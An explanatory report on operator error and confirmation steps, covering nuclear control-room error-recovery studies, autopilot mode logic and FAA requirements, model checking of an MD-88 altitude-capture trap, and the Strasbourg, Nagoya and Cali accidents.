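| Omitting a whole task | 5 / 1,274 | 0.41% | No, because there is no entry to confirm |
| Omitting part of a task | 2 / 4,799 | 0.05% | Rarely |
| Choosing the wrong screen | 4 / 2,062 | 0.20% | Only later, if it names the equipment |
| Choosing the wrong device | 10 / 2,494 | 0.41% | Yes, if it names the device |
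| Wrong operation, such as "open" for "close" | 5 / 1,458 | 0.35% | Yes, if it names the action |
| Right operation in the wrong mode | 8 / 648 | 1.2% | Only if it names the mode |
| Incomplete operation | 6 / 700 | 0.88% | Sometimes, if it shows the amount |

Mode confusion had the highest rate, but that rate is based on only eight errors, and its plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.1% overlaps the range for incomplete operations. The rate of mode confusion in the 2012 experiment was below 0.1%, but the figures imply that Jang and colleagues divided the count for nearly every type of error by the same number of opportunities, about 1,180. The later study counted opportunities separately for each type, which makes more sense because an operator can confuse modes only where the mode matters.

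Mode confusion has also occurred in a real plant. Stubler and colleagues describe an alarm system that locked up when operators entered Ctrl-L in its data transfer mode. The operators had either mistyped or misremembered the command, and Alt-L was a valid command in the system's normal operating mode. A message that named the mode and the effect would probably have stopped them. Stubler and colleagues recommend never giving a dangerous command a name that people could confuse with that of a harmless one.

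Jang and colleagues wanted to estimate how often an error occurs and then goes uncorrected. If $E$ is the probability of an error and $R$ is the probability that the operator fails to recover from it, the error persists with probability $E \times R$. For a series of independent actions, the probability that at least one error persists is

$$1-\prod_i (1-E_iR_i).$$

They then adjust for dependence between actions, because an operator who has just used one control correctly is more likely to succeed with the next one on the same screen. In their example, raising the water level in a steam generator with auxiliary feedwater takes a dozen actions, and they estimate that it fails about once in 200 attempts.

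The values of $R$ come from *An empirical study on the human error recovery failure probability* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2014), which recorded whether 48 students detected and corrected their errors in a mock-up of a digital control room.

Two of the dozen actions in the example are presses of an "Acknowledge" button, a kind of verification step. The calculation counts each press as one more action that the operator might omit. If the button also makes people notice that they have selected the wrong valve, the values of $R$ include that benefit but don't show it separately. The 2015 study does not compare controls with and without the button, so the error rates show what still goes wrong when such steps are present, but not how many errors the steps prevent.

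### What trained crews catch

Jang, Jung and Seong (2016) measured error recovery in 48 graduate students. Kim and colleagues point out that students in a laboratory may not recover from errors as licensed operators do, so they turned to training records from full-scope simulators.

In those records, crews committed 140 unsafe acts and recovered from 47, about a third. A colleague started 32 of the recoveries, and the person who made the error started the other 15. The average recovery took about three and a half minutes, but a few slow ones raise that average. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted to the times implies that half of the recoveries came within about a minute.

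A written procedure prompted 23 of the recoveries, usually because a later instruction led the crew to check the equipment again. An alarm or indicator prompted only five. The remaining 19 had other or unclear cues, and in some of these someone noticed a slip immediately and corrected it.

The simulators in that study copied older control rooms. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compares the results with those from 165 training sessions in simulators of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor design with a fully digital control room. The table shows how many errors the crews did not recover from.

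| Activity | Older control rooms | Digital control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 1 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 60 of 83 (72%) | 106 of 146 (73%) |
| Carrying out actions | 11 of 20 (55%) | 67 of 77 (87%) |

Digital control rooms seem to make it easier to correct a wrong reading. Park and colleagues suggest that the large shared display and the operators' own workstations help by making information easy to reach. Errors in carrying out actions, however, seem harder to correct in digital control rooms than in older ones. This difference is probably not due to chance, but the two groups also worked in different plants and through different scenarios. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra work of finding and arranging displays contributes to it. Other crew members may also be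 unable to see easily what an operator is doing at a private screen. In the older control rooms, they caught eight of the 11 cases in which an operator forgot a simple control action.

Whatever its cause, this result matters more as plants become more digital. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) notes that new reactor designs will probably have fully digital control rooms and that existing plants are adding digital systems.

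The types of error suggest that, despite the 87% figure, digital controls don't need more confirmation steps. Of the 77 errors in carrying out actions, 65 were omissions, including seven failures to notify people outside the control room. The other 12 were errors of commission, such as operating the wrong device or moving it in the wrong direction. A confirmation step could have appeared in those 12 cases at most. A procedure that keeps track of unfinished steps would be more useful for the 65 omissions.

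The students in the 2015 experiment made a different mix of errors, and only seven of the 40 were omissions. The laboratory results alone suggest that confirmation messages could address more than half of all errors. The training records make that look too optimistic for real crews, who have to deal with alarms, instructions and each other while they operate the controls. Existing confirmation steps may also have stopped some wrong entries before anyone could count them, but the records don't show whether this happened.

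Park and colleagues also report an experiment in which 36 licensed operators and 36 students each ran a simplified simulator alone. In the simpler of two simulators, participants could raise the reactor's power automatically by setting a target and then pressing "Go" as a verification step. They had to keep watching the core temperature, because the reactor would trip if it rose above 399°C. Many students stopped watching once the automation was running. The students' error rate was about four times as high on automated tasks as on manual ones, though the statistical evidence is weak. The licensed operators showed no clear difference. Pressing "Go" might have helped a student notice a wrong target, but the typical error came after that step.

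People working alone rarely corrected their errors. In the more complex simulator, the students recovered from none of their 82 errors and the licensed operators from three of their 27. Participants recovered in two ways. Some noticed the error within a couple of seconds and checked the procedure or display again. Others noticed it only when the procedure repeated the task or sent them to a related system, as happened in all three recoveries in the complex simulator.

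A confirmation step right after an entry relies on the operator noticing the error within seconds. Operators in the complex simulator never noticed their errors that quickly without a prompt, though a prompt might have changed that. The recoveries that did happen support adding another check later in the procedure, when the operator can see what the equipment has done.

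## How does an autopilot change mode, and what must pilots confirm?

An airliner's autopilot can change mode when a pilot selects a new one or by itself, and it almost never requires the pilots to confirm the change first. The main exception is a change to the programmed route, which takes effect only after a pilot completes a separate step. For other changes, the aircraft displays the new mode, and airline procedures require the pilots to check it.

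### The systems involved

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to follow a target such as a heading or an altitude. The flight director works out the same steering commands but shows them as bars or symbols on the pilots' main displays for a pilot to follow by hand. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engine power. The flight management computer stores the route with its speeds and altitudes, and sends the other systems commands for following it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies these systems in the United States. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, groups the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle together as a flight guidance system.

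Pilots use a panel just below the windscreen to select modes and set targets for the next few minutes, such as a heading or a rate of climb. They use a keyboard and small screen to program the flight management computer for the rest of the flight. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on each pilot's main display, shows which modes are active (controlling the aircraft now) and which are armed (due to take over when their conditions are met).

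Pressing one button can also change two modes. An aircraft can hold its speed by adjusting the engines or by raising and lowering its nose, and the FAA wants designs that prevent pilots from selecting both methods at once. When a pilot chooses a mode that holds speed with the nose, the autothrottle therefore has to change mode too.

Pilots can turn the autopilot on with a single switch. If the flight director is already on, the autopilot should start in the flight director's mode or a compatible one. A pilot who has not read the annunciator may therefore turn the autopilot on without knowing which mode it will use.

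### One climb and level-off

Suppose an MD-88, an older twin-engine airliner, is flying level at 2,100 feet, and a controller clears it to climb to 5,000. The sequence below follows the description of this autopilot in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002).

| What happens | Active pitch mode | Armed mode |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is level at 2,100 feet | ALT HLD (altitude hold) | None |
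| A pilot sets 5,000 in the altitude window | ALT HLD | ALT |
| A pilot selects a climb of 2,000 feet per minute | VERT SPD (vertical speed) | ALT |
| A pilot decides to climb at a fixed airspeed instead | IAS (indicated airspeed) | ALT |
| The aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | ALT CAP (altitude capture) | None |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | ALT HLD | None |

The pilots make the first three changes and the autopilot makes the last two. ALT CAP smooths the level-off, because an aircraft that climbed at full rate until it reached 5,000 feet would overshoot or lurch. The names are easy to confuse, but ALT is the armed mode, which puts a limit on the climb, and ALT CAP is the active mode that flies the last part of it. ALT disarms when ALT CAP becomes active.

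Nothing in this sequence asks a pilot to confirm a mode. Setting 5,000 in the window also arms ALT without a separate command.

### Four kinds of mode change

| Kind of change | Example | When a pilot agrees to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by a pilot | Pressing the IAS button during a climb | On pressing the button |
| Armed earlier and triggered later | ALT CAP taking over near 5,000 feet | On arming it, perhaps several minutes before |
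| Made by the system to protect speed | The autothrottle switching itself on when the aircraft gets too slow | Never |
| Caused as a side effect of another input | A pilot ending altitude capture by turning the vertical speed wheel | Only if the pilot knows about the side effect |

A pilot's selection takes effect without a prompt, even if the mode is a poor choice. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a non-profit safety organisation, quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer set 6,100 feet and chose flight level change mode for the descent. The captain pointed out that this mode gave no protection for the altitude restrictions further along the approach. The first officer meant to choose this mode, so a confirmation step would not have prevented the mistake.

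Arming is a form of management by consent in which the pilot agrees in advance. This suits a level-off, because an autopilot that waited for confirmation near 5,000 feet would climb through its target altitude if the pilots were too busy to respond. But the pilot's consent can be out of date by the time the mode takes over, for instance if a controller has since changed the clearance.

The flight guidance system protects against unsafe speeds without the pilots' consent, and federal rules require this protection whenever the system is in use. The FAA accepts an autothrottle that "wakes up", or engages automatically, at an unsafe speed, provided it is obvious to the crew that it has engaged and why. Sustained protection should also trigger an alert. A low-speed alert should be both audible and visual, while a high-speed alert needs only to be visual because aircraft must already have an audible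 overspeed warning.

Mode changes that occur as side effects are the hardest to deal with because the pilot is doing something else at the time. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who engages a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft. It does not prescribe how the system should respond to these conflicting commands, but says that the result should be apparent.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "indirect mode changes" for changes that depend on the system's own logic, its interpretation of a pilot's input and the conditions it senses. Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback. Training does not always provide that understanding. *Reducing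 Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) describes research on the MD-11 airliner which found that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of the system's rules. Modes with similar-looking names could also produce very different flight paths.

### Confirming a change to the route

Boeing flight management computers have an Execute key, marked EXEC. When a pilot edits the active route, the key lights up and the map display shows the edited route as a dashed line. The aircraft keeps following the old route until the pilot presses the key to make the new one active. Choosing "erase" discards the changes. Airbus computers hold a route change in a temporary flight plan, which the map also shows as a dashed line until the pilot inserts or erases it.

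Both are inspection and transfer steps. The map makes some errors easy to see. If a pilot picks a waypoint on the wrong side of the aircraft, the dashed line turns back the way the aircraft came. A mistyped altitude restriction is less obvious because the map shows the route from above and gives altitude only as a number. If a pilot has misunderstood the clearance, the map won't reveal the error because it will show the route they intended.

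The flight management system requires the key press but doesn't check whether anyone has looked at the map, and the pilot who typed the change can execute it alone. Airlines therefore add a procedure. ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, recommends one called CAMI, for "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene". The pilot flying confirms entries with the other pilot before activating them, so a second person can catch an error before it does harm. The pilot flying then watches the mode annunciations and steps in if necessary.

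Inputs on the panel have no such holding stage. If the autopilot is following a selected heading and a pilot turns the heading knob, the aircraft turns. Pilots use the panel when a controller wants something done now, so an extra step would hinder them more there than in route planning. However, the FAA notes that pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs, and have set the wrong target on a control that combines two knobs on one shaft. Pilots who changed aircraft type have also confused the button that disconnects the autothrust with the go-around button, which commands the power and climb for abandoning a landing. The FAA's remedies are mostly physical, such as knobs of different shapes, controls in consistent positions, and enough resistance to discourage accidental use.

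### Altitude cross-checks and spoken callouts

Pilots can enter a wrong altitude in the altitude window without triggering a warning. Crews commonly guard against this by having one pilot set the altitude and both check it against the controller's instruction. The autopilot does not enforce this check, so the aircraft will start to climb even if the second pilot has not checked the setting.

Airlines vary in how pilots make such checks. The FAA's *Operational Mode Awareness*, a set of recommendations from an advisory committee on airline training, mentions pilots pointing to the altitude window to confirm an altitude a controller has assigned. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) also tells pilots to check their main flight or navigation display for the result of every target they enter. This is more useful than rereading the panel, because the displays show what the system has received.

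*Altitude deviations*, a study based on ten pilots' reports of errors made while using automation to change altitude, treats the cockpit as an error-tolerant system, one that can detect and correct its own errors. In this view, a cross-check does not need to prevent a wrong entry, as long as someone corrects it before the aircraft reaches the wrong altitude.

For modes, the usual procedure is a callout. When the annunciator changes, a pilot reads out the new mode, and at some airlines the other pilot responds. According to the FAA's advisory committee, Boeing and Airbus both recommend announcing mode changes but leave airlines to write their own procedures. The committee describes four approaches:

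- Pilots say mode changes aloud. This gives both of them a chance to notice the change, but adds work when they are already busy.
- Pilots communicate without speaking, for example by pointing at the annunciator. This is useful if one of them is talking on the radio, though they can still miss a change.
- Each pilot checks silently. This keeps the cockpit quiet, but neither the other pilot nor an examiner can tell whether a pilot has checked.
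- Pilots combine these methods. They might check expected changes silently, but call out unexpected ones and any changes during a critical manoeuvre such as a go-around.

The committee sees the combination as potentially better than any single method. It reserves callouts for the changes that matter most, but a pilot has to notice a change and recognise it as unexpected before calling it out. A pilot who misunderstands the automation may take a harmful change for a normal one. Calling out every change avoids this problem if crews actually do it, and experiments and cockpit observations have tested whether they do.

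A callout differs from a confirmation step because the aircraft has already changed mode by the time the pilot speaks. It is more like an operator's acknowledgement in a computerised nuclear procedure, except that the operator can set the pace of the procedure and a pilot cannot pause the aircraft. A callout's value therefore depends on how much time remains to correct any problem, and also on whether the pilot understands the mode. The committee considers it more important for pilots to know what a mode will do, and what will follow it, than to say its name. It recommends simulator training in which the mode changes unexpectedly and pilots practise recovering.

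Management by consent plays a small part in mode changes. US policy relies instead on holding pilots responsible, so a pilot can be responsible for a mode change without having had a chance to refuse it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) states that the pilot flying is controlling the aircraft whether the automation is on or off, and that each pilot must be fully aware of the aircraft's current and desired path. The document is advisory, so an airline can adopt other procedures.

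### What the rules require of the aircraft

The federal rule on autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329 (*Flight guidance system* in the eCFR), requires manufacturers to design the controls and displays to minimise crew errors and confusion. The displays must show the current mode, including any armed modes, transitions and reversions (changes back to a more basic mode). The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because the system may have changed mode since the pilot set the switch.

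The rule does not require the crew to consent to a mode change. It dates from 2006, when the US Department of Transportation cited vulnerabilities in existing flight guidance systems and differences between US and European standards as reasons for it. It applied to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so older aircraft could keep their original mode logic.

The FAA's circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. Manufacturers may propose another, but they must still comply. The FAA lists the version with Change 2 as active, but the following points come from the text issued in 2016 with Change 1.

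Designers may give the autothrottle separate arm and engage functions to prevent accidental use. The pilot first arms the system to make it ready and then engages it to make it act, much as some reactor operators turn a collar before pressing a shutdown button. The circular offers separate functions only as an example, so manufacturers can protect against accidental engagement in other ways.

When an armed mode becomes active, the annunciator should briefly draw attention to the change, for instance by boxing or flashing the new mode for 10 seconds. Active and armed modes should also have different positions and colours. The circular limits sounds to special cases. An autopilot may change mode many times in a flight, so pilots would soon stop noticing a chime for each change, and the chime could interrupt radio calls. However, a pilot who is looking out of the window for those 10 seconds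 may see only a steady label afterwards.

The FAA says that "mode annunciation alone may be insufficient" to communicate a mode change, especially under high workload. It therefore advises manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a change and to add an alert if necessary. This is sensible, but it leaves manufacturers to judge which changes are dangerous enough to need an alert.

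In an earlier policy statement, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, the FAA abandoned the assumption that pilots would feel when an autopilot was doing something wrong. The statement cites a 1991 incident in which an airliner in cruise rolled into a steep bank and lost nearly 10,000 feet before the crew recovered. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that pilots might barely notice. One commenter on the policy objected that more alerts could make pilots depend on the automation and watch it less. The FAA replied that alerts supplement a vigilant crew rather than replace it. Both could be right, since a pilot may miss a slow roll without an alert but also pay less attention with one.

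Pilots can turn the automation off with a single action. Each pilot must have an autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel and an autothrottle disconnect button on the thrust levers. They must be able to press either button without letting go of the other control. Pilots can also overpower the autopilot by pushing or pulling hard on the controls. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force disconnects it.

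If a pilot disconnects the autopilot by accident, a distinctive warning sounds until someone silences it, which they can do by pressing the disconnect button again. The crew therefore has to respond, but only after the autopilot has disconnected. Operators in a Westinghouse nuclear plant, by contrast, face a forced delay before they can stop safety injection. Pilots can take over from an autopilot by hand, but nobody can do the injection pumps' work by hand.

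### A routine input that cancels the level-off

Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, studied 22 airline crews flying realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. He described five cases in which an aircraft deviated from its altitude. In one, which Rushby reproduces in detail, the crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after abandoning an approach and then received clearance to 5,000 feet.

The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed ALT, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, while the crew was also retracting the flaps and slats, the captain pressed the IAS button. The pitch mode changed to IAS and ALT stayed armed. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to ALT CAP by itself. ALT disappeared from the annunciator's armed window, and ALT CAP appeared in the pitch window.

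A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This replaced ALT CAP with VERT SPD. Since ALT had already disarmed, the autopilot no longer had an altitude at which to stop climbing. Before the switch to ALT CAP, the same turn of the wheel would only have made the aircraft climb faster towards 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, still climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude". The captain was wrong, because the mode had armed and then disarmed automatically.

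None of the usual checks deals well with this case. The altitude cross-check would have found nothing wrong, because 5,000 was the correct number. An annunciation could not have stopped the captain from turning the wheel, because nobody can read a display and react in a tenth of a second. There was still time to recover, since an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute takes about 15 seconds to cover the last 1,000 feet. A callout of "vertical speed, nothing armed" then might have let the crew level off at the right altitude, but a pilot would have had to notice that a word was missing from the display. People find it harder to notice something missing than something new, and a flashing VERT SPD label would have looked right to a captain who had just set a vertical speed.

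A confirmation step might have worked if it had displayed the message "This will cancel the level-off at 5,000 feet", because the captain did not want to cancel it. The autopilot would also have had to continue levelling off while it waited for a reply. But in that case the designers could keep the altitude limit in force whenever a pilot changes the climb rate, without asking for confirmation.

### What model checking finds

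Designers can search for this kind of trap before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, a list of the conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. His description included only the active pitch mode and whether altitude capture was armed, and left out speeds and exact altitudes.

Rushby then wrote a second state machine for what a pilot might reasonably believe. In this mental model, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or a pilot disarms it. The pilot need not know about ALT CAP at all. If $p$ is the active pitch mode, $a$ is true when capture is armed in the real system, and $m$ is true when the pilot believes the aircraft will level off, the two agree as long as

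$$m = (a \lor p = \text{ALT CAP}).$$

In words, the pilot should expect a level-off exactly when ALT is armed or ALT CAP is active. A program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") tried the possible events in every order and looked for a state in which this was false. The search is a form of model checking. In 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer, it found the sequence that had caught out Palmer's captain:

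| Event | Active pitch mode | ALT armed? | Does the pilot expect a level-off? | Will the aircraft level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms ALT | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already identified this problem in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They modelled the software and examined it by hand for features that can cause mode confusion, including mode changes the pilot did not command. They proposed keeping ALT armed throughout the capture and disarming it only when the autopilot enters altitude hold. With that change, a pilot who adjusted the climb rate near 5,000 feet would still have a limit at 5,000.

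When Rushby made that repair in the model, Murφ detected a new problem. If a pilot armed ALT, began to climb and then pressed altitude hold to level off temporarily at an intermediate altitude, the repaired system would disarm ALT. If the pilot then resumed the climb, the aircraft would go through the selected altitude. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported this case. Rushby changed the model again so that altitude hold would suspend ALT instead of disarming it.

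The next search found a third disagreement. In the model, the pilot could press the ALT button a second time to disarm the mode. Pressing it during capture would disarm ALT, but ALT CAP would remain active and the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby fixed this with a lockout that disables the button during capture. With that change, Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

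Rushby also used the model to test whether a display could make up for a pilot's faulty memory. An added rule let the pilot's belief about whether ALT was armed change at random, as if the pilot had misremembered. This produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that was on whenever ALT was armed, and had the model pilot look at it before every action. The pilot's belief then matched the autopilot's actual state after each action. This is a good argument for checking the annunciator before touching the panel as well as afterwards, but the result holds only if the pilot looks every time.

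Model checking covers every order of events in the model, including some that could not occur in flight. A simulator study includes only the situations its crews meet, so it could miss the trap Palmer described, which appeared only if the captain turned the wheel within a few seconds of a particular moment. Rushby also suggested writing a training manual as a state machine and comparing it with the aircraft. For an aircraft with as many undocumented rules as the MD-11, this could show which omissions from the manual matter.

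The real autopilot may still surprise pilots even if the analysis finds no problems. Rushby did not know whether the model matched the MD-88 exactly, and the pilot's beliefs in it were a plausible guess. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, also used the tool to analyse an automation surprise, but neither analysis can measure how often such surprises happen. The method also leaves out the pilot's attention. In Rushby's final design, a pilot who understands the logic can always predict the level-off, but may not stop to think about it while retracting the flaps and talking to a controller.

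## What went wrong in accidents that followed a wrong or unnoticed mode change?

In three of the four accidents below, and probably in all of them, the automation did what the pilots had commanded. The pilots had either given the command by accident or misunderstood its effect. Each time, a display in front of them showed the active command. Three of the crews overlooked or misread the display, and the fourth read it correctly but could not cancel the command. Cali was the only accident in which a pilot had to complete a separate step before the command took effect, and the pilot completed that step for a beacon near the wrong city.

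### Strasbourg, 1992: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach from the other direction. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the controller warned them that this would cause a delay, so they accepted an approach in which no radio beam marks the correct descent path and the pilots set the descent themselves. The captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

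The Air Inter A320 that crashed near Strasbourg descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal rate as about 800 feet per minute.

On the A320's panel, pilots set the descent with one knob and used a button to switch between an angle and a rate. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A label near the digits named the mode, and the pilots' main displays showed both the mode and the target. The similarity between the two readings had also misled the Airbus crew who entered "33" in 1990, but they noticed the mistake in time.

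The autopilot followed the selection without requiring anyone to confirm it. The airline relied on callouts, and the investigators found that the pilots had left out several. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected it.

The two pilots had never flown together and said little to each other. The captain had nearly 9,000 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The commission also looked into an event from the month before, when the same captain overrode the autopilot of another A320 because its rate of descent had grown to 5,000 feet per minute as it was levelling off. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain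 it. The captain evidently could catch an excessive descent when watching for one, as pilots do near a target altitude, but at Strasbourg there was no level-off to draw attention to the descent.

The commission did not establish how the wrong rate came about. It thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the two modes, or that one of them had dialled in the digits from the briefing without thinking. It considered a fault in the control panel "very improbable". *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a sentence attributed to the report that presents mode confusion as a fact, but the commission listed it only as a hypothesis. Which error the crew made matters less for design than for history, because a display that showed 3,300 and 3.3 in clearly different ways would have helped against either.

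Airbus later made that change, and the display now shows the rate as "-3300". Within a month of the crash, the French aviation authority had already warned airlines about confusing the two modes and asked them to check whether their procedures protected against it, according to the commission's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*.

The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground gets too close. About 95% of airliners covered by international standards had one. France did not require the system, and Air Inter had rejected early versions after testing them in the 1970s because they gave so many false alarms. The airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not installed it.

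### Nagoya, 1994: a go-around that the crew could not cancel

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand towards Nagoya in Japan, following a radio beam down to the runway. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggered the GO lever, which commands a go-around. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) that the first officer did this unintentionally and that the lever's design contributed. The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the direction a pilot's fingers close when gripping that knob.

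Thrust increased, the flight director went into go-around mode and the annunciator showed GO AROUND. About five seconds later the captain said, "You, you triggered the GO lever," and then told the first officer to disengage it. The check that airlines rely on had worked, because a pilot had read the annunciator and announced an unexpected mode, but the crew did not know how to act on it.

To leave go-around mode, a pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. The crew probably pressed the LAND button, which could not cancel go-around mode. If a pilot selected only a new vertical mode, the words GO AROUND disappeared from the annunciator although part of the mode was still active, and this was not in the manual.

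Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably hoping they would bring the aircraft back to the landing path. The investigators could not determine which pilot did this or whether the other knew. The autopilots started in the mode the flight director was already in, as they normally do, and commanded a climb.

The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot, but not in the land and go-around modes. The push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, in the nose-down direction. To regain the climb, the autopilot moved the stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, in the nose-up direction until it reached its limit after about half a minute. For a while the effects of the two surfaces roughly cancelled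 out, so the crew could see little sign in the aircraft's path of how far the surfaces had moved in opposite directions.

The first officer tried three times to move the stabiliser with a switch on the control wheel, but the switch did nothing because the autopilot was engaged. Under the nuclear guidelines, designers should avoid unexplained lockouts like this one.

Airbus originally designed a sound to warn pilots whenever the stabiliser kept moving, in both automatic and manual flight. The British regulator asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it altogether while the autopilot was in command. The remaining indicators were on the console between the pilots, who were both looking ahead in a dark cockpit.

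The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The investigators thought he had not properly checked the annunciator after each instruction to see whether the mode had changed. The first officer did not say that he could not change the mode or that the control wheel was unusually heavy. As the monitoring pilot, the captain should also have called out that the aircraft was too slow and too far above the landing path, but he did not.

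When the first officer disconnected the autopilots, 44 seconds after triggering the lever, the stabiliser stayed at its limit. The stall protection then commanded full thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and at first still tried to land, then increased thrust to go around. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

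Crews had fought the autopilot in the same way in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended" and, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, gave operational benefits or passenger comfort as the reasons for it. China Airlines therefore decided to make the change when a flight control computer next needed repair, and none did in the ten months before the crash.

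China Airlines modified its fleet by September 1994, and the French, US and Japanese authorities made the modification compulsory. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also wanted Airbus to study a better warning of stabiliser movement, and China Airlines to improve how its pilots confirmed mode changes to each other. Both pilots knew the mode, so a routine callout would have added little. But if the first officer had said "land mode selected" and the captain had checked the annunciator and answered that it still showed GO AROUND, they would have known that the button did not work, with most of the 100 seconds left.

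### Cali, 1995: the wrong R

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending into a long mountain valley in Colombia. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the planned route led past Cali airport to a beacon south of it, where the aircraft would turn back to land. The controller offered a straight-in landing from the north instead. The pilots took four seconds to agree, and the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down".

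The pilots wanted to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. Their chart labelled it "R", so one of them typed R into the flight management computer. The computer listed 12 beacons with that letter, starting with the nearest, and the pilot chose the first. That beacon was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 132 miles away.

Rozo was not on the list. Both beacons had the identifier R, but the database could not hold the same identifier twice for one country, according to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996). The company that compiled the database had given R to the beacon in the larger city, so pilots could call up Rozo only by typing ROZO. The same company had supplied the chart, and the Colombian investigators concluded that neither pilot knew the chart and the database differed.

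The map gave good evidence of the error while the change waited for a pilot to press the Execute key. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the dashed line of the new route ran off the edge of the map towards the east-northeast, although the airport was to the south. On the actual flight, after a pilot pressed the key, the aircraft turned left, towards the mountains, and continued to descend.

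American Airlines required pilots to verify the coordinates of a new course and get the other pilot's spoken approval before executing it, but the crew did neither. The investigators blamed time pressure, which the crew had created by accepting the new runway and could have relieved by abandoning the approach.

The Execute key had also failed to stop an error a few minutes earlier, when the captain took a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly and programmed the computer accordingly. This deleted every waypoint in between, including Tulua, which the crew had to report passing. The captain told the first officer, "put direct Cali for you in there", after making the change, and did not ask for approval. Later the captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, without realising that it was behind them.

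After about a minute of flying east, the pilots noticed that they were off course and turned right, towards the line of the runway, but by then a mountain was in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the end of the cockpit recording. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had raised to descend faster. The aircraft struck trees near the summit, and 159 of the 163 people on board died. The investigators could not tell whether the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the speedbrakes had been retracted.

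The aircraft was in the mode the pilots wanted but flying to the wrong place, so strictly speaking this was not a mode error. It is the clearest real example of Norman's problem of levels. The computer required only a key press to execute the change. Any prompt that just asked whether to execute it would have got a truthful yes, because the pilot did want to fly directly to R.

The second pilot's approval would not necessarily have helped either. Both pilots believed that R meant Rozo, so a second pilot who compared the letter with the chart would have approved it. The map or the coordinates would have revealed the error, so the airline's requirement to check coordinates was more useful than its requirement to get approval. But checking coordinates also takes longer, which makes it easier to skip in a hurry.

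Training had not prevented this. American Airlines had taught more than 95% of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which the crew of a Thai Airways Airbus flew into a mountain while trying to work out their position from the computer. It had also begun telling pilots to go back to their charts when the computer confused them.

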